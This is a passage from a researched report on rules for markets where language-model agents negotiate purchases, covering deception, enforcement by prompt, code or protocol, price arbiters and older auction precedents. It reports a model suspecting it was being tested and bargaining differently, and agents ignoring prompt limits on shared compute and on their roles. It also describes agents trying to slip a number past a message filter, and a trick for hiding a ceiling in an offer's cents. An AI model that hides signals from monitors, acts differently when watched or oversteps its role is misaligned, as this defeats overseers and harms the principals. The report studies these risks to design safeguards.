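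These examples don't show how often such lies would work in a real market. Vending-Bench uses language models to simulate suppliers, and Fan and colleagues criticise this design because an agent can manipulate the suppliers' prices. Some agents also realise they are being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders and bargained weakly, so its results may be a poor guide to how it would negotiate with a real supplier.

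### False claims by sellers

Selling agents can mislead buyers too. Besides suppliers that deliver too little, Fan and colleagues included suppliers that try to deceive the buying agent before it agrees to a deal. These suppliers invent deadlines, promise discounts that never arrive or charge a membership fee. The lowest price they will accept is up to 1.5 times an honest supplier's, but still within the range an honest supplier might quote.

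Agents paid the membership scam's fee only three times across all 90 simulated years, while defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers. Models seem better at refusing an unusual charge than at noticing that an ordinary-looking supplier sends bad goods.

Requiring a minimum number of comparisons should help against a supplier that inflates its price, because honest competitors can offer lower prices. A maximum concession step might make the fraud harder to detect. In this simulation, fraudulent suppliers concede more slowly than even the toughest honest ones, and their offers contain no other sign of fraud. If the market forced everyone to concede slowly, honest suppliers would look more like fraudulent ones.

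### Rules against false claims

A market could confirm claims about rival quotes. If an agent said it had an offer of 70, the supplier could ask the market whether a binding quote at that price existed. This would stop agents from inventing quotes and help honest buyers, whom suppliers may otherwise stop believing. But it would also tell suppliers what their rivals charge, which can help them keep prices high together. And the market couldn't check some claims, such as a promise to order more next year.

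A more drastic rule would let agents exchange only numbers. Liang and Xu tested this by repeating their main experiment without text messages. The agreement rate and the share of the maximum surplus captured both fell by about 2.5 percentage points, and negotiations took slightly longer.

This loss is fairly small, but the contract in the experiment contained only a quantity and a payment. Agents negotiating over a specialised part would probably lose more if they couldn't explain what they needed. A ban on text could also remove warning signs. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, the story a supplier tells is often the strongest evidence that it is inflating its price.

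Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration in which agents can talk freely but can't agree on a price through conversation. The buyer sets the terms it will accept, the seller submits a sealed bid, and fixed code decides whether a deal is possible. The consumer then has to approve the deal. A false claim could still influence the seller's bid, but no last-minute claim could persuade the buyer's agent to raise its limit. This is a vendor's demonstration with a single hotel. Sealed bids also don't stop either side from misstating what it would accept.

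### Choosing a model

A principal can gain an advantage before the negotiation starts by choosing a different model. The most detailed evidence comes from Liang and Xu, who tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations. They used a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

A buyer and a seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. If D is demand, the expected profits are

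buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q.

When demand is high, the total surplus is largest if the buyer orders 80 units. These should bring in about 4,561 and cost 2,400 to make, leaving about 2,161 for the two sides to divide. A buyer might pretend that demand is low to avoid paying more. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers did this in about 14% of their turns on average, compared with about 1% for low-demand buyers.

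The agents' split of the surplus depended heavily on the provider. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI models, 50% with Google models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also matched the three providers' flagship models against each other. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini-3-Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
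|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in matches between providers, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But half of its matches as a buyer were against Qwen, by far the weakest seller, and Qwen didn't face itself in these matches. Qwen got the largest share of any buyer against each seller in the table. A firm that had to choose from these three models would have done best to buy with Qwen and sell with GPT-5.2 or Gemini.

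Capability had a clearer effect between models from the same provider. The buyer got 35% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52% when they switched roles. The stronger model earned more as a seller by holding out longer, taking 2.46 rounds on average compared with 2.03.

Requiring everyone in a market to use the same model would not divide the surplus equally. If everyone used Qwen3-Max, buyers would get 91% of the surplus, and if everyone used GPT-5.2, sellers would get 62%. The requirement could also help sellers keep prices high, since Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents usually weakened coordination. Banning messages wouldn't eliminate the differences between providers, which mostly persisted when Liang and Xu removed text. For GPT-5-mini, removing text raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51%.

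### Avoiding contracts that lose money

Weak models' acceptance of loss-making contracts is easier to fix. The baseline models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of their negotiations. Most of these cases came from the two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third baseline, Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason and accepted them in only 2.9%.

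Buyers accepted losses 5.1% of the time and sellers 1.4%, even though the buyers had the private information. Liang and Xu suggest that this is because the buyer's calculation is harder. A seller only has to compare the payment with its cost, while a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell.

Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking both sides' profits when baseline models negotiate. Each principal's software could calculate that principal's expected profit and block any contract where it was negative, without revealing the figures to the other side. This check would be a very small burden compared with most other rules. But like a price cap, it only prevents losses and does not correct a lopsided division of the profit.

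### What the principal tells its agent

Instructions also affect the division of the surplus. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, both agents know each side's discount factor for delay. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40% when the factors were reversed. In theory, they should have received 91% and 13%.

In Liang and Xu's analysis, patience explains about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share. They report that it accounts for 90% of the explained variation, but all the factors in the analysis together explain only 15.4% of the total. The analysis leaves out which provider made the model, so the 90% figure doesn't show that patience matters more than the provider.

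A principal can lie to its agent about how much it loses from delay. To test whether lying raises profit, Liang and Xu gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while keeping the other side's at 0.9, then calculated the principal's profit using its true factor. When the true factor was 0.9, honesty gave the highest average profit for all nine models as sellers, but for only four as buyers. Buyers earned 278 more with GPT-4o-mini, and 234 more with GPT-5-mini, by telling the agent 0.7 instead of 0.9. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most as sellers when the principal told them 0.9.

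These gains are probably overstated. Liang and Xu selected the best of three settings after seeing the results, with 15 negotiations per setting in each condition, so some settings may have won by luck. A separate test confirms that the setting affects profit. But the other side's agent also saw the false discount factor, so the lie may have worked by misleading the opponent. The experiment doesn't show how much a principal would gain by deceiving only its own agent.

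In theory, principals have a more general reason to misreport. Suppose a market requires agents to report the exact limits their principals give them, then sets the price halfway between the buyer's limit and the supplier's. The principals can still lie to their agents, and they face the same choices as the traders in the double auction described earlier. Buyers therefore do best to understate their ceilings, and suppliers to overstate their costs, so some worthwhile trades still fail even though both agents are honest.

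Some worthwhile trades also fail for the same reason as before. A supplier with a cost of 90 would tell its agent 100, which is above the false ceiling of 93 that the buyer's agent works with. The parties lose a surplus of 30 even though both agents are honest. The false ceiling can also make an automatic profit check too strict, because the check would block a purchase at 100 that would gain the firm 20.

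A rule requiring principals to be honest with their agents would be hard to enforce because only the firm knows what the part is worth to it. The market could instead remove the reason to lie by fixing the price, but this would give up some of the gain from trade, as in the earlier comparison with the double auction.

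## How a rule is enforced, by instruction, code or protocol

A market can count the quotes that a firm's agent collects for a part, but it can't check what the part is worth to the firm. How reliably anyone can check a rule also depends on where the rule is written. A requirement to get three quotes can be in the agent's prompt, in the firm's own software or in the market's protocol, which defines what messages agents may send and in what order.

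| Where the rule is | Who can break it | Who can verify it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model, by mistake or under another agent's influence; the firm, by editing the prompt | The firm, usually afterwards | A full record of what the agent did |
| The firm's own code | The firm, by changing the code | The firm, before each payment | The quotes, and any private figure the rule refers to |
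| The market's protocol | The market operator; traders who make their deal elsewhere | The operator, and traders who can read the record | The messages and the identity of each sender |

Suppliers can't see a buyer's prompt or code, so they can't tell whether its agent has to collect three quotes. But much of the benefit of comparing quotes comes from suppliers expecting it, and a rule in the protocol leads them to expect it from every buyer.

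Making a rule visible can also help the wrong side. If a supplier's own software limits its concessions to 5 per round, the buyer has no reason to believe the supplier won't switch the limit off. If the protocol sets the same limit, a supplier that opens high enough can truthfully say it can't come down any faster, as in the earlier example.

The firm's own code can use private information. It can block a purchase at 125 when the firm's ceiling is 120, whereas the market could do this only if the firm revealed its ceiling. The market can enforce a maximum step using only an agent's last two offers, which it already has. It therefore makes sense to put limits based on private figures in each firm's code, and limits that both sides rely on in the protocol.

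### What a prompt can and can't do

Huang and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt can restrain agents that share a server. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units, and more power improves its work. If the total requested, X, is more than 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/X)².

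If all five agents ask for 4 units, they use the server fully and each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8. An agent that cares only about how much power it gets does best by asking for 8, whatever the others do. But if they all ask for 8, each gets only 2.

One prompt ranked the quality of the agent's own work above avoiding an overload, a second reversed this order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the overuse, but neither ended it. Some agents kept making large requests and relied on the others to cut back, even though they saw a report on the overload after each round. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard constraints or better coordination.

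A limit of 4 units per agent, enforced by the server, would have prevented every overload. It would also have stopped the video agent from using 6 units when the text agent needed only 2.

The experiment is only loosely related to negotiation. It involves no prices, and avoiding an overload depends on four other agents whose requests an agent can't see in advance, so some of the overuse may reflect poor coordination more than disobedience. An agent can follow "get three quotes" on its own, so that instruction should be easier to obey. The experiment is more relevant to instructions that ask agents to give up profit for everyone's benefit, such as telling sellers not to coordinate their prices. Huang and colleagues say that such warnings are often insufficient, but none of the three prompts in their pricing experiment included one.

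Another of their simulations involves a rule that an agent can follow alone. One warehouse agent is supposed to pick items from shelves and another to pack them, but the software doesn't stop either from doing the other's job. The packer is faster, so it often has to wait, and it loses points while waiting. It took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The prompts conveyed the rule only through the names of the roles, so an explicit ban might have worked better.

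Agents can also follow an instruction too closely. Huang and colleagues gave a group of trading agents a user's order never to sell a stock, but told them that protecting the user's money was more important. The stock then fell from $100 to $55 during an accounting scandal. In four of six runs, the agents never sold. A buying agent told to get three quotes could make a similar mistake by searching for the third while another firm buys the only part in stock. Code can be just as rigid, but its behaviour is easier to predict.

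### Code between an agent and its actions

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that intercepts an agent's proposed actions and can allow, block or alter them, or ask a person to decide. If a rule required the agent to compare at least three quotes before paying, the software could block the payment tool until it had recorded three.

This works only if every way of paying goes through the software. An agent with access to a company credit card could buy the part on another website. The agent must also be unable to change the rule. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, an agent that coordinates others can ask for more permissions, but a fixed program compares each request with a specification that the agent can't edit.

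Luo and Leon-Garcia also built a prototype and ran three example applications 50 times each. A script automatically approved every action meant for human review. The runs therefore show that software can pause an action for approval, but not that a reviewer would notice a bad one.

Limits in the same software can conflict. One example specification gives a coordinating agent 25 tool calls, meaning uses of outside software such as a search or a message. If a buying agent with the same limit had to get three quotes before buying, and each quote took ten calls, it would run out of calls before it got the third.

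### Checking messages between two parties

A market can bind both the buyer and the seller by putting similar software between them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* does this for Agent2Agent, a communication standard announced by Google that specifies how agents exchange messages but not how they should bargain. Offers, acceptances and refusals must follow a fixed format. If a message breaks a firm rule, for example by referring to a turn that has already passed, the software returns it to the sender with an error. Enforcing a maximum step would need only one more check, comparing each offer with the sender's previous one.

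In the paper's main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued them the reverse. Giving all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second produces the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each of two Llama models negotiated with a copy of itself 30 times in each condition.

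| Condition | Agreements, Llama 3.1 8B | Agreements, Llama 4 Scout | Value achieved, Llama 3.1 8B | Value achieved, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 93.3% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 100% | 100% | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 100% | 100% | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The last two columns show the average share of the maximum value in negotiations that ended in agreement.

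The fixed format seems to have made more negotiations succeed, but most of the difference for Llama 3.1 comes from how the researchers detected agreements. When they read the model's three failed conversations, they found two agreements their software had missed, one of them because the agent never wrote "ACCEPT". The model's success rate was therefore closer to 97%. The remaining differences are one or two negotiations out of 30, which could easily be chance. The format's clearest benefit may be that both sides can tell whether they have a deal.

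Adding the checks had little effect on the average value. For Llama 3.1 it made the results more consistent, lowering the standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. The paper reports the same effect for Llama 4 Scout, but the drop there was only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, which could be chance.

This is direct evidence about checking LLM agents' messages, but the protocol set no minimum number of comparisons or maximum step. The software also can't detect a misleading claim in a correctly formatted message. Both models are fairly weak by 2026 standards, and stronger agents might gain less from a fixed format.

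### Obeying a protocol and responding to its incentives

The same paper includes a sealed-bid auction in which three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bid affects whether an agent wins but not what it pays. This makes the auction incentive compatible. To stop agents from changing their bids, the protocol requires each one to submit a code derived from its bid before revealing the bid. Software can then check that the two match.

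Each model took part in 30 auctions, and the agent with the highest value always won. When that agent ran on Llama 4 Scout, it bid its true value of 90 in every auction. When it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it bid exactly 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

These errors didn't matter here, because any bid above 65 wins if the other agents bid their true values. But if the second agent had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost, and the first agent would have missed a profit of 10. Checking only whether the right agent won would have shown no difference between the models.

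An agent obeys a protocol if its messages follow the rules, and software can check this from the messages alone. It responds to the protocol's incentives if it would change its behaviour when doing so earned it more. Testing that requires the agent's private value, which an experimenter knows but a market operator usually doesn't.

Even Llama 4 Scout's perfect record doesn't show that it responded to incentives. It may have bid honestly because that was its best strategy, or it may bid its true value in every auction. The paper doesn't test the same agents in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, which would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that bids 90 for an item worth 90 gains nothing in such an auction, so a strategic agent would bid less.

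*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. A matching mechanism pairs participants, such as workers and employers, using the preferences they report. In deferred acceptance, one of the best-known mechanisms, each worker first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps its preferred applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected worker has another employer to apply to.

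Hoshino and colleagues compared several such mechanisms with free negotiation between LLM agents. The mechanisms generally produced more efficient and more stable matches. A match is stable when no two participants would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. LLM agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments, which used deferred acceptance and a variant designed to be more efficient.

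But the agents weren't always more truthful under a mechanism called top trading cycles than under the modified version of deferred acceptance, even though only top trading cycles guarantees that no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Some of their honesty may therefore come from habit or from how the prompt describes the mechanism. The experiment involves no prices, so it applies to purchasing only by analogy.

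An agent's habit of bidding truthfully does no harm in a market where honesty is the best strategy, but it leaves the agent open to exploitation in the double auction described earlier. The habit is also unreliable, because a firm that switches models can change how truthfully its agent bids while all the agent's messages still follow the protocol.

### A coded arbiter

A market can also take the price out of the agents' control. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a program that sets the price between a buyer and a seller. The paper is a vendor's demonstration of its own technology, with worked examples but no experiment.

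In one example, a consumer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz and has a private ceiling of $1,000. As in Cognizant's hotel demonstration described earlier, agents can't agree on a price through conversation, and sellers submit sealed bids. Software on each seller's side submits the bid, based on a private floor, and the language models can't choose any of these numbers. Cognizant says this keeps agents from accepting bad terms out of excessive kindness to each other.

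Let S be the seller's floor and U the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's catalogue price. If S is greater than U, there is no deal. Otherwise, the arbiter chooses the price p that maximises

(U − p)(p − S),

which is the midpoint, (U + S)/2. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution for two parties with equal bargaining power.

In Cognizant's example, a package has a catalogue price of $1,050 and a floor of $910. If the ceiling is $1,000, the arbiter sets the price at $955. The table shows the price the formula would give if the seller reported a false floor.

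| Reported floor | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $910 (true) | $955 | $45 | $45 |
| $980 | $990 | $80 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $90 | $0 |
| Above $1,000 | No sale | $0 | $0 |

The arbiter calculates every one of these results correctly, but Cognizant acknowledges that its formula has no safeguard against misreporting. Keeping the numbers away from the language models stops an agent from inventing them, but the firm that supplies the seller's floor can still overstate it.

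The seller doesn't need to know the buyer's exact ceiling to gain from this. If it expects ceilings to be spread evenly between $910 and $1,050, it does best by reporting a floor of about $957. It then loses a third of its sales, but its expected gain rises from $35 to about $47. An honest buyer's expected gain falls from $35 to about $16, and the expected total from $70 to about $62, which makes this exploitation even by the strict definition.

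The seller can also affect the price through its catalogue. For a buyer with a ceiling of $1,200, the catalogue price limits U to $1,050, so the arbiter sets the price at $980. If the seller raises its catalogue price to $1,300, U becomes $1,200 and the price rises to $1,055, even though the seller still reports its floor honestly. The seller might lose customers who buy directly from the catalogue, but it could avoid this by using a separate catalogue for the arbiter.

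Cognizant also warns that the final price can reveal private limits. A seller that reported $910 and received $955 can work out that the buyer's ceiling was 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. If the same buyer returns with the same ceiling, the seller can report $1,000 and take the whole surplus. The buyer can find the seller's floor with the same calculation, without buying anything first. It could reject the offer of $955, restart with a ceiling of $911 and get a price of $910.50. To prevent this, the market could limit how often a buyer may restart a negotiation for the same purchase.

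Every bid passes through the arbiter, so it could easily enforce a minimum comparison count by withholding all offers until three sellers had bid. It would still have to verify that the sellers were independent. A maximum step would have no purpose, since neither side makes a series of offers.

But comparing sellers saves the buyer less under this formula than in ordinary competition. If three honest sellers have floors of $910, $920 and $930, the buyer receives offers of $955, $960 and $965. If the sellers could undercut each other, the price would fall to about $920. Sellers could compete under the arbiter by reporting floors below their true ones, but they would risk a loss. A seller with a true floor of $910 that reported $850 would have to sell to a buyer with a ceiling of $900 for $875.

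A different formula would fix part of this problem. The arbiter could choose the seller with the lowest floor and pay it the second-lowest floor, or the buyer's ceiling if that was lower. Sellers would then do best by reporting their true floors. The buyer would still have a reason to understate its ceiling, because it would pay the ceiling it reported whenever only one seller could meet it.

Whoever runs the arbiter learns both sides' reported limits and could share them or change the formula. Cognizant therefore expects such arbiters to need operators that both sides trust, and notes that an arbiter could become a bottleneck for the market.

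### Limiting what an agent discloses

The rules so far restrict how agents use information. Software can also restrict what they reveal, which directly affects the gap between what the two sides know. Huang and colleagues conclude from their bargaining experiment that a remedy has to address this gap, and that resisting high opening offers isn't enough.

In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, software can inspect messages before they leave the firm and block them or remove sensitive details. A simple filter could block any sentence that states the buyer's ceiling of 120. This would have helped the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment that told the seller their budget when asked. But the filter would miss a sentence such as "we can go slightly above 115".

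A language model might catch that sentence, but Luo and Leon-Garcia note that such checks are probabilistic, slower and more expensive than fixed rules. Blocking a message can also reveal information. If an agent answers questions about paying 110 or 130 but never about 120, the seller can guess that 120 is the buyer's limit.

Huang and colleagues tested a filter against agents that were trying to get around it. One agent had to communicate the number 35,000 to another, while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numerical information. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the first two had ten rounds to succeed. They failed in all ten runs, because the sender's hints were either explicit enough to be blocked or too vague for the receiver to understand.

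This suggests that a filter can work, but hiding a number is easier in a negotiation because offers have to contain numbers. A buying agent that secretly favoured a supplier could reveal a ceiling of 120 by offering 66.20, using the cents for the last two digits. Requiring whole-number offers would prevent this particular trick. Agents could also agree on a code beforehand, which the agents in the experiment couldn't do, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini.

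It is safer not to give the agent the ceiling. The firm's software could authorise offers up to 70, then raise the limit to 80 if the supplier refused. The agent could reveal its current limit but not the ceiling. The software shouldn't simply answer whether a given price is acceptable, because the agent could find the ceiling by asking about one price after another. The firm might lose some deals with this approach if the supplier walked away before the software raised the limit.

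A firm can adopt these protections without waiting for a market rule. They don't help if the supplier learns the ceiling from another source, and they can't hide everything that weakens the buyer's position. A buyer that needs a part by Friday has to ask for delivery by Friday, so the supplier learns that the buyer is in a hurry. The buyer could ask for prices for several delivery dates to hide which one it needs, but this would make more work for the supplier.

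## Fixed rules against agents that adapt

A rule can stop working once traders learn to operate under it, even if software prevents every violation. Markets for LLM agents are too new to show how this develops over several years, but three older markets have longer records: a tournament between programmed buying agents, Italian auctions for roadworks and US auctions of radio spectrum. In each, participants responded to a rule in a way its designers didn't want, and the rule was then revised.

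None of these markets required buyers to compare a minimum number of sellers, so they are evidence about that rule only by analogy. The tournament comes closest to current markets because its buyers were autonomous. The bidders in the spectrum auctions were people, although those auctions eventually limited how bids could change.

### A tournament for buying agents

In the Trading Agent Competition, research teams enter programs that trade in a simulated market. In its supply-chain game, which began in 2003, six agents each run a computer manufacturer for 220 simulated days, buying components from eight suppliers and selling finished PCs to customers. An agent requests quotes and then accepts or declines the suppliers' offers. The suppliers are fixed programs that don't bargain.

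The rule that caused trouble was the suppliers' pricing formula. As Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues explain in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, the price depended on how much of a supplier's capacity before the delivery date was still free:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity / total capacity).

A component with a base price of 100 cost 50 on the first day, when all capacity was free, and 75 once other agents had reserved half the capacity. Customers were willing to pay between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of a PC's components, so parts bought at half price were almost certain to be profitable.

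One agent, TacTex, requested 8,000 units of every component from every supplier on the first day of its first qualifying game. About a month later, most agents were placing very large first-day orders. This made sense for each agent, because waiting meant paying more for whatever the others had left. But they were ordering parts for much of the year before they knew how many PCs customers would want. When demand was low, they all had too many parts and cut their prices. In one semi-final group, the agents lost an average of $17.5 million.

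The University of Michigan's team had its agent, Deep Maize, block these orders. It asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of output, to be delivered within 30 days. No supplier could deliver that, but each reserved the capacity until Deep Maize replied the next day. Rivals whose requests came later in the queue got useless offers. Deep Maize then accepted at most 14,000 units. The organisers had foreseen such requests and gave lower priority to agents that declined offers. This penalty affected only later days, when priority mattered less because most agents did their buying on the first day.

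Blocking helped the other agents too. Average profits were $3.97 million per agent in games with blocking, compared with a loss of $4.02 million in games without it, though the difference was only marginally significant. Estelle and colleagues then ran controlled simulations with variants of Deep Maize. Without blocking, each additional agent that bought aggressively reduced the group's total profit by about $20.9 million. Yet in the only stable combination of fixed strategies, meaning one where no agent could gain by switching alone, four of the six agents bought aggressively. Waiting for the agents to learn to buy less aggressively would therefore not have solved the problem.

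### Two revisions of the tournament's rules

For 2004, the organisers changed the pricing formula, divided the customer market into segments and charged agents for storing parts. First-day orders stayed high in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that, in games without blocking, first-day orders were still 14% higher than in 2003.

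The charge probably had so little effect because it applied to parts in the warehouse, so an agent could still order on the first day and spread the deliveries over the year. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' simulations, higher storage charges did reduce first-day orders somewhat, so the increase from 2003 may reflect what teams had learned from the first tournament.

The new pricing formula made Deep Maize's version of blocking too expensive, but another team found a variant. Its agent, FreeAgent, blocked only the cheaper components and bought processors at low first-day prices along with everyone else. FreeAgent later paid about 88% of the base price for the other components, compared with 61% for one rival, but still won the final with an average profit of $10.3 million. Three agents recovered by placing large backup orders the next day. Deep Maize, whose team had introduced blocking a year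 earlier, was left with thousands of processors it couldn't use and lost $5.1 million on average.

Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) explain in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* that the 2005 revision made suppliers keep about half of their future capacity for later business, so no agent could reserve nearly all of it on the first day. Suppliers also recorded how often each agent's requests led to orders. They quoted higher prices and offered fewer parts to agents with poor records. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, call the 2004 redesign unsuccessful and say that the 2005 one appears to have greatly reduced the importance of first-day buying.

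The table shows results from the three finals, as measured by Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues in *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*. Surplus achieved is a percentage of what a planner with complete information could have produced.

| Final | Surplus achieved | Customer demand left unmet | Manufacturers' share of the surplus achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60.1% | 42.2% | 11% |
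| 2004 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 9% |
| 2005 | 87.7% | 19.0% | 4% |

The revision accounts for only part of the improvement in 2005. Suppliers also had 10% more capacity that year, and the agents were better. Under the 2005 rules, six simple agents that came with the game's software achieved only 54.4% of the possible surplus. Jordan and colleagues warn that the rule changes prevent definitive comparisons between years.

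The manufacturing agents did not gain from the better market. Their share of the possible surplus fell from about 6.6% in 2003 (0.11 × 60.1) to 3.5% in 2005, while suppliers and customers got more. Participants with a vote on the rules might have opposed this revision even though it increased the total surplus.

Agents also kept adapting after 2005. According to Collins and colleagues, they could see only the highest and lowest prices in the sales market, so some made isolated offers far below the going price to mislead their rivals' forecasts. Large opening orders also continued. *TacTex-05* (Pardoe, Stone and VanMiddlesworth, 2006) describes how the 2005 winner used records of earlier games against the same opponents to estimate how their opening orders would affect prices before planning its own.

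One part of the 2005 solution, in which suppliers charge more to buyers with a low ratio of orders to requests, would conflict with a minimum comparison count. If an agent has to collect three quotes for every purchase, at least two of every three quotes lead to no order, so suppliers would be penalising buyers for following the rule. A market with both protections would have to set the acceptable ratio below one third.

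### Contracts awarded to the average bid

Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, study Italian public contracts awarded by a rule that judged each offer against the others. The winner was the bid closest to a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme bids. The usual argument for such a rule is that a firm offering an unusually low price may be unable to finish the job.

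Suppose ten firms bid for a road repair, and the authority discards the lowest and highest bids before calculating the average. If all ten bid 98, they tie and a lottery picks the winner. A firm that can do the work cheaply gains nothing by bidding 90, because the authority discards its bid and the average stays at 98.

A group of firms can shift the average in its favor even when a single firm can't. Suppose three members of a four-firm group bid 90, the fourth bids 96, and the six other firms still bid 98. The authority discards one bid of 90 and one of 98. The remaining eight average 95.75, so the bid of 96 wins. If the work costs 80, the group's expected profit rises from 7.2 (a 40% chance of earning 18) to 16.

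The authority also pays 2 less in this example. Something similar may have happened in practice. In a 2012 version of their paper, Conley and Decarolis found several suspiciously cooperative groups whose bidding may have saved the authorities a lot of money. A strategic response can therefore defeat a rule's purpose without raising prices, although the authority can't rely on that.

Conley and Decarolis developed statistical tests of whether firms coordinated their bids and their decisions to enter auctions. They checked the tests on auctions where a court case had revealed coordination. According to the 2011 version of their paper, these auctions involved eight cartels active between 1998 and 2003. The tests performed well, so they applied them to roadwork auctions, described in a web appendix, that local authorities in five northern regions held between 2005 and 2010.

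A switch to first-price auctions, in which the lowest bid wins and sets the price, led to a major shakeout among bidders. Conley and Decarolis interpret this shakeout using their results on coordinated groups. In the example, a firm that bid 90 to move the average would now win the contract at 90, so extra low bids would no longer help a partner. Firms that had mainly supplied such bids would have lost their role. But the switch also brings back the risk that the winner can't finish the job, and it makes cover quotes useful again.

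A market for agents could easily repeat the original mistake by discarding quotes far from the average before counting them, or by limiting opening offers to a band around recent prices, as de Avila-Armenta and colleagues did in their simulated freight market. A seller with several accounts could then move the average by submitting quotes it never expected to win with. A reference price that current participants can't influence would be safer, but it would go out of date as costs change.

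### Messages hidden in bids

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned many spectrum licences at once. Bidders could raise their bids on any licence, and all of them stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. This let bidders respond to prices across the country, but it also let them send each other messages.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999) describe "code bidding", in which a bidder used the last few digits of a bid to name another market. Suppose two firms are competing for the licence in market 214, and one of them also has the leading bid in another market, at $1,200,000. The other firm outbids it there with $1,320,214. From the last three digits, the rival can tell why it has a new competitor and that it should give up market 214 to get rid of that competitor. If it does, both firms can buy their licences more cheaply.

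In the 1996–1997 auction that Cramton and Schwartz examined, only a small fraction of bidders commonly used such signals. Prices in markets where signals appeared were about the same as elsewhere, but the bidders that relied on signals won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it overall. Comparing prices market by market could have missed the effect, because a threat in one market can lower the price in another. The firms that signalled may also have differed from the rest in other ways that lowered the prices they paid.

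In 1997, the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for disclosing its strategy through the trailing digits of its bids. It later changed the format so that bidders chose from nine fixed increments instead of typing an amount. A bidder could raise a bid by at most 90% in one round. The format is a real-world example of a bounded concession, though its purpose was to restrict jumps and signals rather than to protect a less informed party.

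The new format made it much harder to write a market number into a bid, but three successive choices from nine increments still give 9³ = 729 combinations, enough to encode most three-digit numbers. Bidders could also signal without a code. If a firm loses its lead in one market and immediately outbids the rival in another, the rival can probably guess why. Cramton and Schwartz call this a retaliating bid. To prevent it, the FCC would have had to hide who was bidding or stop firms from responding across markets, which would also have made it harder to assemble useful combinations of licences.

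Restricting digits would achieve little against LLM agents that can exchange text, since they could write the message openly. The precedent is more relevant to markets that allow only numbers, where a fixed set of steps would leave less room for hidden signals.

### Keeping a rule or revising it

A market operator that finds a strategic response has to decide whether changing the rule is worth it. Keeping the rule has several advantages:

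- Suppliers can predict it. If they think the operator may soon relax a minimum comparison count, they have less reason to offer a low price now, especially to buyers with whom they hope to sign long contracts.
- Developers can test their agents against the rule once, and auditors can check compliance with the same code every year. After a change, every principal has to update its software at about the same time.
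- Nobody gains from lobbying for an exemption if the operator can't grant one. In the supply-chain game, Collins led the 2005 revision and, like his co-authors, also entered agents in the competition. Nothing suggests that he favoured his own agent, but a commercial market would need a clearer separation between those who write the rules and those who trade under them.

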